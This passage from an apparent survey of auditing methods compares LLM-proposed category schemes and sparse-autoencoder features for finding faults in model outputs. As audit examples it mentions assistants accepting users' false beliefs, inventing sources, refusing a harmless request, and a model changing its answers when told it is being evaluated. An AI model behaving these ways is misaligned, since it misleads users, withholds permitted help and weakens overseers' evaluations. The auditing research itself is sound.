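They compared Calliope with Urania under differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one text hardly changes the output. The two systems did about equally well when a judge had to find the one conversation that did not belong with five others, so Calliope's groups were about as coherent as those made from embeddings. Calliope did much better when the judge had to match conversations to cluster descriptions. Much of its advantage therefore came from the descriptions, though its groups also agreed better with known labels. The privacy guarantee requires noise that disrupts clustering more than it disrupts keyword counts, so the advantage may well be smaller for an auditor who doesn't need the guarantee and can use ordinary k-means.

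Calliope also costs more, because a language model has to process every text several times. A run on over a million short requests to voice assistants and similar software cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

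## Having a language model propose the categories

Calliope's language model proposes topics from a list of frequent keywords. In several other systems, a model reads a sample of the texts and proposes categories such as "the assistant accepts a false belief". A model then checks every text in the corpus against these categories. Clio instead groups the texts first and describes the groups afterwards.

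If a language model proposes the categories first, the analyst can give it a goal, such as "group these conversations by how the assistant fails". K-means on ordinary embeddings can't take such an instruction and will usually group by topic.

### What a stated goal changes

*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) tested this with 1,024 short texts that could be sorted by topic, language or writing style. Language models wrote the texts to cover every combination of four topics, four languages and four styles (tweet, screenplay, rap and poem). The researchers compared their method, GoalEx, with LDA and with k-means on two embeddings, E5 and Instructor. Instructor accepts an instruction along with each text, so they could give it the goal too. The scores are average F1 in per cent, where F1 combines precision and recall for each known group.

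| Goal | Random groups | LDA | E5 | Instructor | GoalEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 27 | 28 | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| Language | 27 | 83 | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Writing style | 27 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 31 |

E5 recovered the topics almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the languages. Including the goal in Instructor's prompt didn't help. LDA could separate the languages because they use different words. GoalEx did well on topic and language but barely beat chance on style. Its style score rose to 45 with stronger models (GPT-4 to propose categories and GPT-3.5 to assign texts).

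On real news articles from the *New York Times*, GoalEx scored 76 when grouping by country, against 55 for the best alternative. It had no clear advantage when grouping by ordinary topics. It scored 87, 71 and 70 on the AG's News, DBpedia and *New York Times* collections, against 84, 82 and 69 for Instructor.

None of these baselines extracted a facet before embedding. A pipeline that first extracted each text's language would presumably have separated the languages too, so the experiment shows an advantage over embedding raw text but not over a system like Clio.

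### Proposing and testing categories

GoalEx takes a corpus, a goal and the number of categories wanted, K. It prompts a language model with the goal and randomly chosen texts to propose eight category descriptions. The prompt fills at most three quarters of the model's context window. GoalEx repeats this with other texts until it has 30 to 50 candidate descriptions. Each candidate has to be a statement that is true or false of a single text, such as "conveys sadness".

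A second model, the assigner, then receives one candidate and one text at a time and answers yes or no, with instructions to answer no when uncertain. The answers form a matrix A, in which A(x, j) is 1 if candidate j is true of text x and 0 otherwise.

Many candidates overlap, so GoalEx selects K of them that together cover most texts with little overlap. It then proposes more candidates based on the texts that no candidate fits, for five rounds in total. With only one round, the score on *New York Times* topics fell from 70 to 48, but the score on AG's News stayed about the same.

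### Selecting categories by integer programming

Let sⱼ be 1 if GoalEx keeps candidate j and 0 if it drops it. The number of kept categories that fit text x is

mₓ = Σⱼ A(x, j) sⱼ

Ideally, mₓ is 1 for every text. GoalEx charges a penalty of 1 for a text with no category and λ for each category beyond the first. Wang and colleagues usually set λ to 0.5, so missing a text costs twice as much as covering it once too often. This penalty isn't a linear function of mₓ, but adding a variable aₓ for each text turns the task into an integer linear program, which standard software can handle:

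minimise Σₓ aₓ

subject to aₓ ≥ 1 − mₓ, aₓ ≥ λ(mₓ − 1), Σⱼ sⱼ = K and sⱼ ∈ {0, 1}

Minimising pushes each aₓ down to the larger of its two lower bounds, which is exactly the penalty for that text.

Suppose an auditor has five conversations in which the assistant failed, and the model has proposed four categories.

| | What the assistant did | A: accepts a false belief | B: invents a source | C: refuses a harmless request | D: gives false information |
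|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreed that cash income never needs declaring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Agreed that rice left out overnight is safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Backed up a user's false claim with an invented study | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Made up a journal reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Refused to explain how to "kill" a frozen program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With K = 2 there are six possible pairs. If GoalEx keeps A and B, conversation 3 has two categories (penalty 0.5) and conversation 5 has none (penalty 1), for a total of 1.5. The totals for the other pairs are 1 for A and C, 2.5 for A and D, 2 for B and C, 2 for B and D, and 0 for C and D. GoalEx therefore keeps C and D.

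That solution is correct for the program but poor for the auditor, because "gives false information" doesn't distinguish flattering users from inventing sources. With K = 3, the best choice is A, B and C, with a total penalty of 0.5. The alternatives have total penalties of 1 (B, C and D), 1.5 (A, C and D) and 3.5 (A, B and D). The penalty measures only coverage and overlap, so when K is small a vague category can easily score better than two informative ones.

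The formula also makes rare faults easy to miss. A category that fits five texts can reduce the total by at most 5, so in a corpus of 10,000 texts the program will probably drop it in favour of a broader category. An auditor should read the whole list of candidates with their counts, including those the program dropped.

Checking every combination by hand is practical only for very small cases, since there are about 5.9 million ways to choose 8 categories from 30 candidates. A simpler rule, which repeatedly adds the category that covers the most new texts, did worse than the integer program on all three news and encyclopaedia collections. On AG's News, it scored 70 and the integer program scored 87.

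Wang and colleagues also tried GoalEx on 12 collections without known groups, including customer complaints and people's comments on faulty summaries written by a language model. One error category it produced from the comments was missing information, with subcategories such as omitted timelines. Crowd workers who saw a text and two descriptions picked the right one 80 per cent of the time for GoalEx, 71 per cent for Instructor and 56 per cent for LDA. The comparison somewhat favours GoalEx because its descriptions were phrases, while those for the other two methods were lists of five keywords.

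### TopicGPT and TnT-LLM

GoalEx proposes categories from separate batches and selects among them afterwards. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a single list, starting with two example topics. The model reads one text at a time and either places it under an existing topic or adds a new one. The system then merges near-duplicate topics and removes rare ones. To assign the rest of the corpus, the model receives the whole list, picks a topic for each text and quotes the passage that supports its choice.

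In tests on 14,290 Wikipedia articles and 32,661 summaries of US Congress bills, TopicGPT generated its topics from about 1,000 texts in each collection. The scores below combine purity with a measure that penalises splitting one official category across several topics.

| Corpus | TopicGPT | LDA | SeededLDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bills | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

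TopicGPT's lead over LDA on the bills is small, and Li and colleagues later found purer groups with LDA on similar data (discussed in the first section). The two results are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues' purity score doesn't penalise splitting a topic across several groups. Still, they give little reason to prefer TopicGPT for ordinary topics on accuracy alone.

TopicGPT's clean-up step is a problem for audits because it removes rare topics. On the bills, it removed any topic that came up fewer than ten times in the 1,000-text sample, including "Culture", which had only 23 bills in the full collection. Pham and colleagues recommend trying different thresholds, but a lower threshold won't help if the sample contains no examples of a fault, which is likely when the fault is rare.

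According to Löwe and Silcock, TnT-LLM (Wan and colleagues, 2024) has a language model summarise a sample of documents, draft categories from the first batch of summaries, and add, split or merge categories as it reads later batches. The analyst can state what the categories should be about. Löwe and Silcock left TnT-LLM out of their comparison because its code is not public.

### LLooM's mixture of both orders

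LLooM, the system in *Concept Induction*, uses embeddings to decide which passages the model reads together. It picks out quotations from each text and shortens them to a few bullet points, then clusters the bullet points from all texts together with HDBSCAN. A text with three bullet points can therefore contribute to three clusters.

LLooM asks the model for patterns that some members of a cluster share, rather than a description of the whole cluster, because a summary of a noisy cluster tends to be vague. The model writes a name and a test question for each pattern. On misogynistic posts, BERTopic produced the topic "women, power, female", while LLooM produced "Dismissal of women's concerns" and the question of whether the post dismisses or invalidates women's fears, concerns or experiences. The analyst can steer the process with a phrase such as "social issues", which LLooM inserts into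 its prompts.

Next, a model rates on a five-point scale how well each text fits each concept. If a text fits no concept, or only concepts that match at least half the corpus, LLooM can put it through another round. This is a sensible defence against categories like "gives false information" in the toy case.

The researchers compared LLooM with BERTopic on toxic comments, political posts, paper abstracts and statements about the consequences of AI research. On average, LLooM produced twice as many high-quality topics as BERTopic and covered 93 per cent of texts, compared with 78 per cent for BERTopic. However, a member of the research team reviewed the results, and each LLooM run used at most 200 texts. In separate tests with known concepts, LLooM also recovered at least 16 per cent more of the subtle concepts than BERTopic or GPT-4 prompted directly.

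### A model that directs the process

TopicGPT and TnT-LLM follow a fixed sequence of steps. In Löwe and Silcock's agentic system, an orchestrating model decides what to do next. It usually starts six or seven proposers, each reading a different sample or looking for categories of a different breadth. Another model merges their drafts. An auditor then tries to place unseen texts in the merged categories and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

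When a category gets low ratings, the orchestrator can send an investigator to search the corpus and recommend a merge, split, new category or other change. A critic checks the categories for overlap, gaps and unclear boundaries. The orchestrator normally stops when the critic raises no serious objections, the categories cover more than 85 per cent of the audited texts and every category has an average confidence of at least 4. A cheaper model then assigns all the texts in the corpus to categories.

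Löwe and Silcock tested the system on seven labelled collections. The table compares its adjusted Rand index with those of TopicGPT and k-means on OpenAI embeddings. K-means always received the true number of categories.

| Corpus | Categories | K-means | TopicGPT | Agentic, true number given | Agentic, no number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries | 77 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
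| Assistant queries (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Assistant queries (MASSIVE), by intent | 60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| The same queries, by domain | 18 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Reddit comments, by emotion | 27 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Stack Exchange titles | 121 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

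The reported 47 per cent improvement over the best earlier method compares scores of 0.56 and 0.38, obtained when both systems are given the true number of categories. An auditor doesn't know that number. Without it, the agentic system's average score falls to 0.44, about 15 per cent above k-means, which was still given the number. That is a respectable result, but the agentic system found only 35 categories among the 121 Stack Exchange forums and did much worse than k-means there.

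TopicGPT's low scores come partly from the set-up. Löwe and Silcock gave it no example topics, because examples could have leaked the right answers, and it made only five categories for the 77 kinds of banking query. The narrowness of its topics apparently depends heavily on such examples.

Most of the agentic system's success seems to come from using several proposers and merging their drafts. Removing the auditor, critic and investigator lowered the average score by only 0.01. They helped more when the first draft was poor, correcting most of the error in the number of categories when each proposer was given half as many texts.

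### Cost

GoalEx runs a separate query for every pair of text and candidate category, so 100,000 texts and 30 candidates need three million queries. LLooM also scores every pair, but in batches. Its runs cost $1.44 on average, and scoring accounted for about 80 per cent of that. At the same rate, scoring 100,000 texts against 20 concepts would cost at least $575.

TopicGPT and the agentic system reduce this to roughly one call per text by putting the whole list of categories in the prompt. Assigning texts with a cheaper model also helps, but such a model can miss most of the texts in a category. Wang and colleagues gave Flan-T5, a small open model, the correct descriptions of the DBpedia categories. It recognised only 26 per cent of the texts about artists and 28 per cent of those about written works, although it almost never put a text in the wrong category. An auditor who used it to count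 the texts showing a fault could find only about a quarter of them.

The agentic system's assignment step cost $22 to $24 for all seven collections, about 82,000 texts in total. Discovering the categories cost another $224 to $292 at the usual per-token prices, or $100 with the monthly subscription that Löwe and Silcock recommend. Embedding the same texts for k-means cost $0.39. The discovery cost depends mainly on the number of categories, not texts, so it matters less for a large corpus.

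### Sensitivity to wording and order

Wang and colleagues extensively reworded GoalEx's prompts, and most scores moved by three points or fewer. The largest changes came when they reworded the assigner's prompt, with the score falling from 71 to 63 on DBpedia and rising from 76 to 82 on news by country.

TopicGPT's list of topics is less stable. Shuffling the sampled bills increased the number of topics from 79 to 118, and using example topics written for Wikipedia increased it to 147. Pham and colleagues still call the system stable because its agreement with the official categories barely changed (0.57 originally, 0.55 in both variants). That is a fair argument for a general overview of a corpus, but an auditor cares about the individual categories, and a fault may get its own category in one ordering and be merged into a broader one in another. Order also affects searches for associations.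 In a shuffling test covered in a later section, a language model found planted correlations inconsistently.

A practical response is to run the proposal step several times, varying the samples and their order, and to keep categories that appear only once as leads to check. The agentic system similarly marks a category as less certain if only one proposer found it.

### Categories the model expects

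A language model may propose categories that such a corpus usually contains, or misread an ambiguous text as something familiar. In the agentic system, the model that merges the drafts read a bank customer's complaint that "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back" as a complaint about a loyalty reward, but the customer meant cash from an ATM. The auditor had trouble fitting other texts into the resulting category. The investigator then found at least 15 complaints about ATMs and none about rewards, so the system rewrote the category's description.

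The model may also propose categories that don't fit the goal. When GoalEx's default models had to group texts by writing style, the proposed styles included "health and wellness advice", which is a topic.

This approach tests every category against the texts, a step that embedding pipelines often skip. Pham and colleagues make the assignments easier to verify by requiring quotations, and Löwe and Silcock test the categories on texts that weren't used to create them. These checks catch categories that don't fit the corpus, but they are much worse at revealing categories the model failed to propose. A person can look for those by reading the texts that fit no category, but may miss an unusual fault in texts that also fit a familiar one.

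Checks can also remove real categories. The agentic system correctly found separate groups of questions about two small blockchains, EOSIO and Tezos, which had 19 and 15 titles in the Stack Exchange corpus. The audits found only a few examples of each, so the investigator judged the groups too small and merged them into a larger one.

### Overlap and texts without a category

In the 12 open-ended GoalEx collections, 66 per cent of texts fitted at least one selected category and 60 per cent fitted exactly one. Wang and colleagues regard this as a limitation but argue that leaving a text out may be better than forcing it into an incoherent group. If the user needs one category per text, GoalEx can use a model to choose the best match.

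Overlap between categories is often useful in an audit. Conversation 3 in the toy case has two faults, and assigning it to only one category would understate the other fault. When categories overlap, the auditor should report each category's share separately and not expect the shares to add up to 100 per cent. The 34 per cent without a category are a bigger concern, since they could include faults the proposer missed.

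It is also hard to decide consistently which texts fit no category. The CLINC150 collection contains 1,000 queries that fit none of its 150 categories. One run of the agentic system placed 109 of these queries in a category, while another created categories such as general trivia and placed 711.

### When to use this approach

Proposing categories first is a good choice when the auditor can say which aspect of the texts matters, especially if that aspect cuts across topics. It also suits a search for a few dozen categories with explicit rules that the auditor can apply to new data. Wang and colleagues did not test more than 50 categories. The corpus should be small enough for a model to read every text, unless the auditor can accept estimates from a sample.

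Embedding first is better for a very large corpus, hundreds of narrow groups, or rare groups of near-identical texts such as spam campaigns. Every text influences the clusters, whereas a language model proposing categories is given only a sample. Embedding first also takes so little compute that you can repeat it with different settings. Miller and Alexander chose MiniLM partly because it runs quickly on an office computer.

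An auditor who has the resources to use both methods should probably embed and cluster the texts first, then give a language model the goal of the audit and samples from each cluster. The model then sees texts from small clusters that a random sample would miss, and it can still propose categories that span several clusters.

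## Grouping and comparing texts by interpretable features

With an SAE, the analyst can also choose which aspect of the texts to compare, and every text in the corpus still influences the result. Jiang and colleagues use an SAE to build embeddings in which each number has a description, such as "mentions of dogs". They use these embeddings to compare corpora, group texts and search for texts with a given property. They also look for features that occur together, which is how they found the stock phrase in Tulu-3's training data.

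### From tokens to an embedding

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one, at each of its layers, by a list of numbers called an activation. Single numbers in this list rarely have a clear meaning. An SAE turns the list into a much longer one in which most numbers are zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formulas. The encoder computes the latents a from the activation x:

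a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each latent has its own set of weights, which form one row of the matrix W_enc. The encoder multiplies the numbers in x by these weights, adds them up and adds a constant from b_enc. The function σ usually sets negative results to zero, so a latent is active only if the weighted sum is high enough. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

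Training minimises the following loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the second term keeps the number of active latents per token small, each latent tends to specialise in a recognisable concept, although the formula does not guarantee this.

Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE from the company Goodfire. It has 65,536 latents and was trained on activations from layer 50 of the language model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed chatbot conversations. Llama serves only as a "reader", which processes the texts without answering them. The texts can come from people or any other model, so one reader and its SAE are enough for all of them.

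The researchers make one embedding per text by taking each latent's highest activation over all the tokens. For example, if the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had just three latents, the embedding of "Sorry, which file?" would be a list of three numbers, one per latent.

| Latent | "Sorry," | "which" | "file" | "?" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Request for clarification | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
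| Table formatting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The embedding is (3.1, 2.6, 0). For counting, the researchers reduce it to (1, 1, 0), which records only whether each latent was active. Taking the maximum preserves brief details that an average would dilute. In a 1,000-token text with a single apology, the average for the apology latent would be about 0.003, but the maximum would still be 3.1.

Long texts have more chances to activate a latent by accident. If a latent activates wrongly on one token in 1,000, it will appear at least once in about 10 per cent of texts with 100 tokens and 63 per cent of texts with 1,000. An analyst who compares a terse model with a wordy one should therefore check whether a difference persists among responses of similar length.

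To describe each latent, a language model separately receives ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and states what the activating phrases have in common. Goodfire had already labelled its latents using chatbot conversations, but Jiang and colleagues sometimes relabelled the important ones using texts from the corpus they were studying.

### Dataset diffing

Dataset diffing, which looks for properties that are more frequent in one corpus than in another, is a simple subtraction with these embeddings. For each latent i, the researchers calculate fᵢ, the share of texts in which it is active. To compare a target corpus T with several others, they subtract the highest share among the others:

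dᵢ = fᵢ(T) − maxⱼ fᵢ(Cⱼ)

If a latent is active in 30 per cent of the target model's responses and in 10 and 18 per cent of two other models' responses, the difference is 30 minus 18, or 12 percentage points. Subtracting the highest of the other models' rates, rather than their average, means that a habit the target shares with one other model doesn't count as distinctive.

The researchers relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences, and a language model combines them into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks every response for each property in these hypotheses. The SAE is used to discover the properties, but the differences between models reported below come from the judge's checks. The procedure drops latents with a difference below 3 percentage points, so it would normally miss a fault that appears in only 2 per cent of the target's responses.

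Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on two collections with known differences: film descriptions sorted by genre, and chatbot answers in different tones, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 rated how well the five latents with the largest differences matched the known answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. For action films, a latent for "action movie plot developments and dramatic confrontations" scored 1. For romance, "will they/won't they writing tropes" scored 0.5.

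The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when simply given both sets of texts and asked for the main difference. The SAE can clearly recover known differences, but these tests give no reason to prefer it to a language model when both corpora fit in one prompt.

### Grok-4 and nine other models

The researchers then compared models on 1,000 real chat prompts to find anything that set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from nine other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. As a baseline, a language model described the differences between the responses to each prompt, and the researchers clustered or summarised these descriptions. The table lists some of the SAE's findings and the closest finding from the clustering baseline. The figures are percentage points above the next-highest model.

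| Model | SAE finding | Lead | Closest baseline finding | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | 46.3 | Invites further interaction | 46.1 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context | 45.6 | Acknowledges ambiguity and offers to try again | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables | 38.1 | Uses tables | 34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted characters | 35.4 | None | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or similar | 50.9 | Opens in a conversational or appreciative way | 13.1 |

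Grok-4 tends to ask for context. For example, it was given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with the question of how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier, answered under two interpretations and invited the user to clarify.

The baseline also found Grok-4's invitations and GPT-OSS's tables, so the SAE's advantage is smaller than the average difference per hypothesis suggests. Part of the advantage comes from precise wording, since a judge can recognise "Of course!" more easily than an "appreciative" opening, and the exact phrase produces a much larger difference. Wording also affects the SAE's own results. The paper's headline figure for Grok-4 clarifying ambiguities is 20 points, less than half the figure for asking for more context.

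Summaries tend to omit details such as the corrupted characters. These characters could come from a fault in saving the responses rather than from the model, so an auditor should check the raw output before reporting them.

A further experiment gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, either without a system prompt or with one saying that it was being evaluated. The evaluation prompt raised the share of responses that stated the problem's objective by 23 percentage points and the share that gave a step-by-step analysis by 22 points. A prompt saying that the model was being deployed in production also made step-by-step breakdowns more common, by 18 points. The researchers compared each prompt with no prompt, not the two prompts with each other, so much of the change may come from having any system prompt at all rather than from mentioning evaluation.

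### Trends across OpenAI's models

To find gradual changes, Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept the latents whose frequency rose with each successive model, relabelled the 50 with the largest overall increase and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses. Nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs became steadily more common. Personalised offers of further help, such as "If you want me to explore [specific detail] more, let me know!", began with GPT-4.1.

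The judge's check matters because some latents' frequencies will rise across all five models by chance. If a latent's five frequencies were in random order, they would be ascending in 1 of 120 cases (5! = 120), which would produce roughly 500 false trends among about 61,500 labelled latents. Sorting by the size of the increase removes many of them, but a rise across all five models is weak evidence by itself.

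The researchers also looked for trends in responses to particular kinds of prompt. They found about 70 pairs of a prompt feature and a response feature that increasingly occurred together. They chose one to test, largely out of interest, which suggested that newer models personify objects more when playing a character. They wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o and found that personification did increase, and that GPT-5 did it almost every time. Testing on new prompts makes this finding much more convincing but provides little evidence about the other pairs.

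### The cost of comparing corpora

The language-model baselines used roughly 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models against nine others each | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two related models | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| System prompts against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

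The saving is largest when an analyst compares many models, because the reader processes each response only once and the analyst can reuse the embeddings. The baselines have to process the responses again for every comparison.

These totals cover only generating hypotheses. Checking ten hypotheses on 1,000 responses from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgements, which could easily cost more than generating the hypotheses. An auditor can reduce this cost by checking only a sample. The SAE method also needs access to the reader's internal activations, either through a service such as Goodfire's or by running a model with 70 billion parameters.

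### Targeted clustering

To group texts by a chosen aspect, the analyst writes a phrase such as "step by step reasoning" and keeps only the latents with similar descriptions. Jiang and colleagues then measure how similar two texts are by their active latents, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one.

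Suppose solution A to a mathematics problem activates latents for money, shopping and "first… then". Solution B activates money, shopping and direct calculation, and solution C activates speed, distance and "first… then". A and B share two of their four latents (0.5), while A and C share one of five (0.2), so A is closer to B. If the analyst keeps only the latents about reasoning, A's similarity to B falls to 0 and its similarity to C rises to 1. Finally, spectral clustering treats the texts as a network and divides it where the links are weakest.

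The first section's example used this method, with 500 latents, to group worked solutions from the GSM8K collection by reasoning style rather than subject. Instructor, the embedding model that accepts instructions, still grouped them by subject when the researchers told it to group by reasoning style.

As a check on the groups, a language model assigned each text to one cluster, given only the text and the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its original texts that the model puts back into it.

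| Embedding | Cluster | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Time, distance and speed | 42% |
| Ordinary | Costs, purchases and change | 94% |
| Ordinary | Counting objects | 98% |
| SAE, reasoning latents only | Steps marked by "First" and "Then" | 75% |
| SAE, reasoning latents only | Reasoning linked by "so" and "since" | 55% |
| SAE, reasoning latents only | Direct calculation | 73% |

The simple average is 78 per cent for the ordinary clusters and 68 per cent for the SAE's, compared with 33 per cent for random assignment, so the SAE's clusters were no more cleanly described than the ordinary ones. This isn't surprising, because a solution can easily contain both "first" and "so", but few problems are about both shopping and speed. The advantage of the SAE's clusters is that they group texts by what the analyst asked about.

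The researchers also measured how tightly each cluster's texts were grouped in the ordinary embedding, compared with a random sample. Clusters made from ordinary embeddings were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random, but the SAE's clusters were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter. An analyst using ordinary embeddings would therefore have had little chance of finding the SAE's groups.

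Results on other collections were mixed. On 960 invented news paragraphs, the SAE separated topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style better than ordinary embeddings or Instructor. On real film descriptions, where the goal was to group by how characters were described, the SAE's five clusters averaged only 40 per cent reassignment accuracy, and one scored 17 per cent, slightly worse than chance. Instructor's clusters averaged 64 per cent but mostly followed genre.

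On tweets with known sentiments and emotions, the researchers found no combination of phrases and number of latents that recovered the labels. One reason they suggest is that an SAE may have many latents for sadness and few for surprise. Clustering may then separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Before relying on targeted clusters, an analyst should at least count the latents for each category of interest.

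### Features that predict an outcome

Sometimes each text has a score or label, such as the number of clicks on a headline or whether a rater preferred a response. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for features that predict this score or label. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the method trains an SAE on ordinary text embeddings, selects the predictive latents and has a language model describe them. The descriptions become hypotheses, such as that headlines with a certain feature get more clicks.

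*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives more detail. For the selection step, one option is LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

Σₓ (yₓ − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ zₓᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

where yₓ is the outcome for text x, zₓᵢ is the activation of latent i and βᵢ is that latent's weight. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the latents with non-zero weights are the ones the method selects. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it at all.

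In an audit, the outcome could be a judge's verdict on whether a response flatters the user. The auditor could use the selected features to decide where to look, but not to establish what causes the flattery. Adding covariates to the regression helps rule out some other explanations. For example, if raters like long responses, and long responses often contain lists, lists may appear to predict approval until the analyst controls for length.

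Peng and colleagues also cite work that used SAEs to predict human judgements of model responses. That work found high win rates for toxic responses, which would be a serious fault in preference data.

Using a text's ordinary embedding is simpler than combining the activations of all its tokens, but it loses some detail. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict their token-based latents from ordinary embeddings and had particular trouble with some, including those for web addresses and command-line options. HypotheSAEs may therefore be less suitable for finding small formatting quirks.

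Testing thousands of latents against an outcome also produces false positives. If 1,000 latents were unrelated to the outcome, about 50 would still appear significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings SAEs to economics research, therefore proposes generating many hypotheses and then using statistical tests designed for checking many at once.

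An auditor can also look for features that accompany a classifier's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five doctoral students tried it on a model that sorts news articles. They generally liked it, but some features had no clear meaning, and the students couldn't always tell from the short excerpts whether the model or the reference label was wrong. One student said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

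### Missing, incomplete and mislabelled features

An SAE can only detect concepts for which it has a latent. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with smaller SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Dataset diffing became notably worse, and the smallest SAE, with about 16,000 latents, had none labelled as Croatian or Slavic, so it missed a planted pattern in Croatian texts. With ordinary embeddings, such texts would still influence the clusters even if no one had named their shared feature.

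The gaps are more worrying when an auditor is searching for harmful content. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of them. They suggest that the other 6 per cent may be missing because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". An auditor who finds no abuse with this SAE therefore can't conclude that the corpus contains none.

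Some results from their search experiment also support this. They searched for documents with a given property and measured how highly the matching ones ranked, where 1 means that all of them came first. In the Pile, a large collection of pretraining texts, the SAE scored 0.06 for sexually explicit documents and 0.18 for angry or hostile ones. A baseline using ordinary embeddings and example phrases from a language model scored 0.44 and 0.46. These were two of the SAE's three worst results on the Pile relative to the baseline, while the two methods were about equal when averaged over all queries. The SAE had latents with suitable descriptions for both searches, so the removed features don't fully explain its low scores.

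A latent can also miss examples of its own concept. In feature absorption, a more specific latent takes over some of the cases a general one should cover. For example, a latent for apologies might stay inactive when a model apologises for refusing a request, because another latent represents apologetic refusals. The count for apologies would then be too low, and a difference between two models' counts could reflect which kinds of apology they make rather than how often they apologise.

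Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar gap between languages. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

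Descriptions can also be wrong. Another latent in the same study detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An analyst searching for Italian content by filtering latent descriptions would have missed it. Relabelling the important latents on the corpus under study reduces such errors, but only for latents the analyst has already selected.

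Text length is a more practical limit. Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and Jiang and colleagues used only texts shorter than that. Agent transcripts are often much longer. An analyst could split them and take each feature's maximum over the pieces, but the reader model would then process each piece without the earlier context. It might miss a contradiction between an agent's final report and what the agent did at the start.

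### Whether simpler methods do as well

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the large test on 113 classification tasks mentioned in the first section. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary methods improved results when they used validation data to choose the best method for each task. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE for 14 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAEs. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

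They also tested taking each latent's maximum over the tokens, as Jiang and colleagues do. On 60 tasks, SAE classifiers that used this method beat ordinary ones 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE classifiers that used only the last token. The figure fell from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary classifiers also had a good way to combine tokens.

Peng and colleagues reply that such tasks supply the concept in advance. This applies to all these results, but less well to two faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their data. One latent, which seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, was often active on sentences that a well-known test set had labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the set's labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used another latent to find that AI texts ended with a full stop more often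 than human texts in a dataset for telling the two apart.

Logistic regression on the model's activations could identify both faults, but it needed labels, and the researchers had first noticed the faults by looking at SAE latents. An SAE therefore wasn't necessary to identify the faults, though it may have made them easier to notice.

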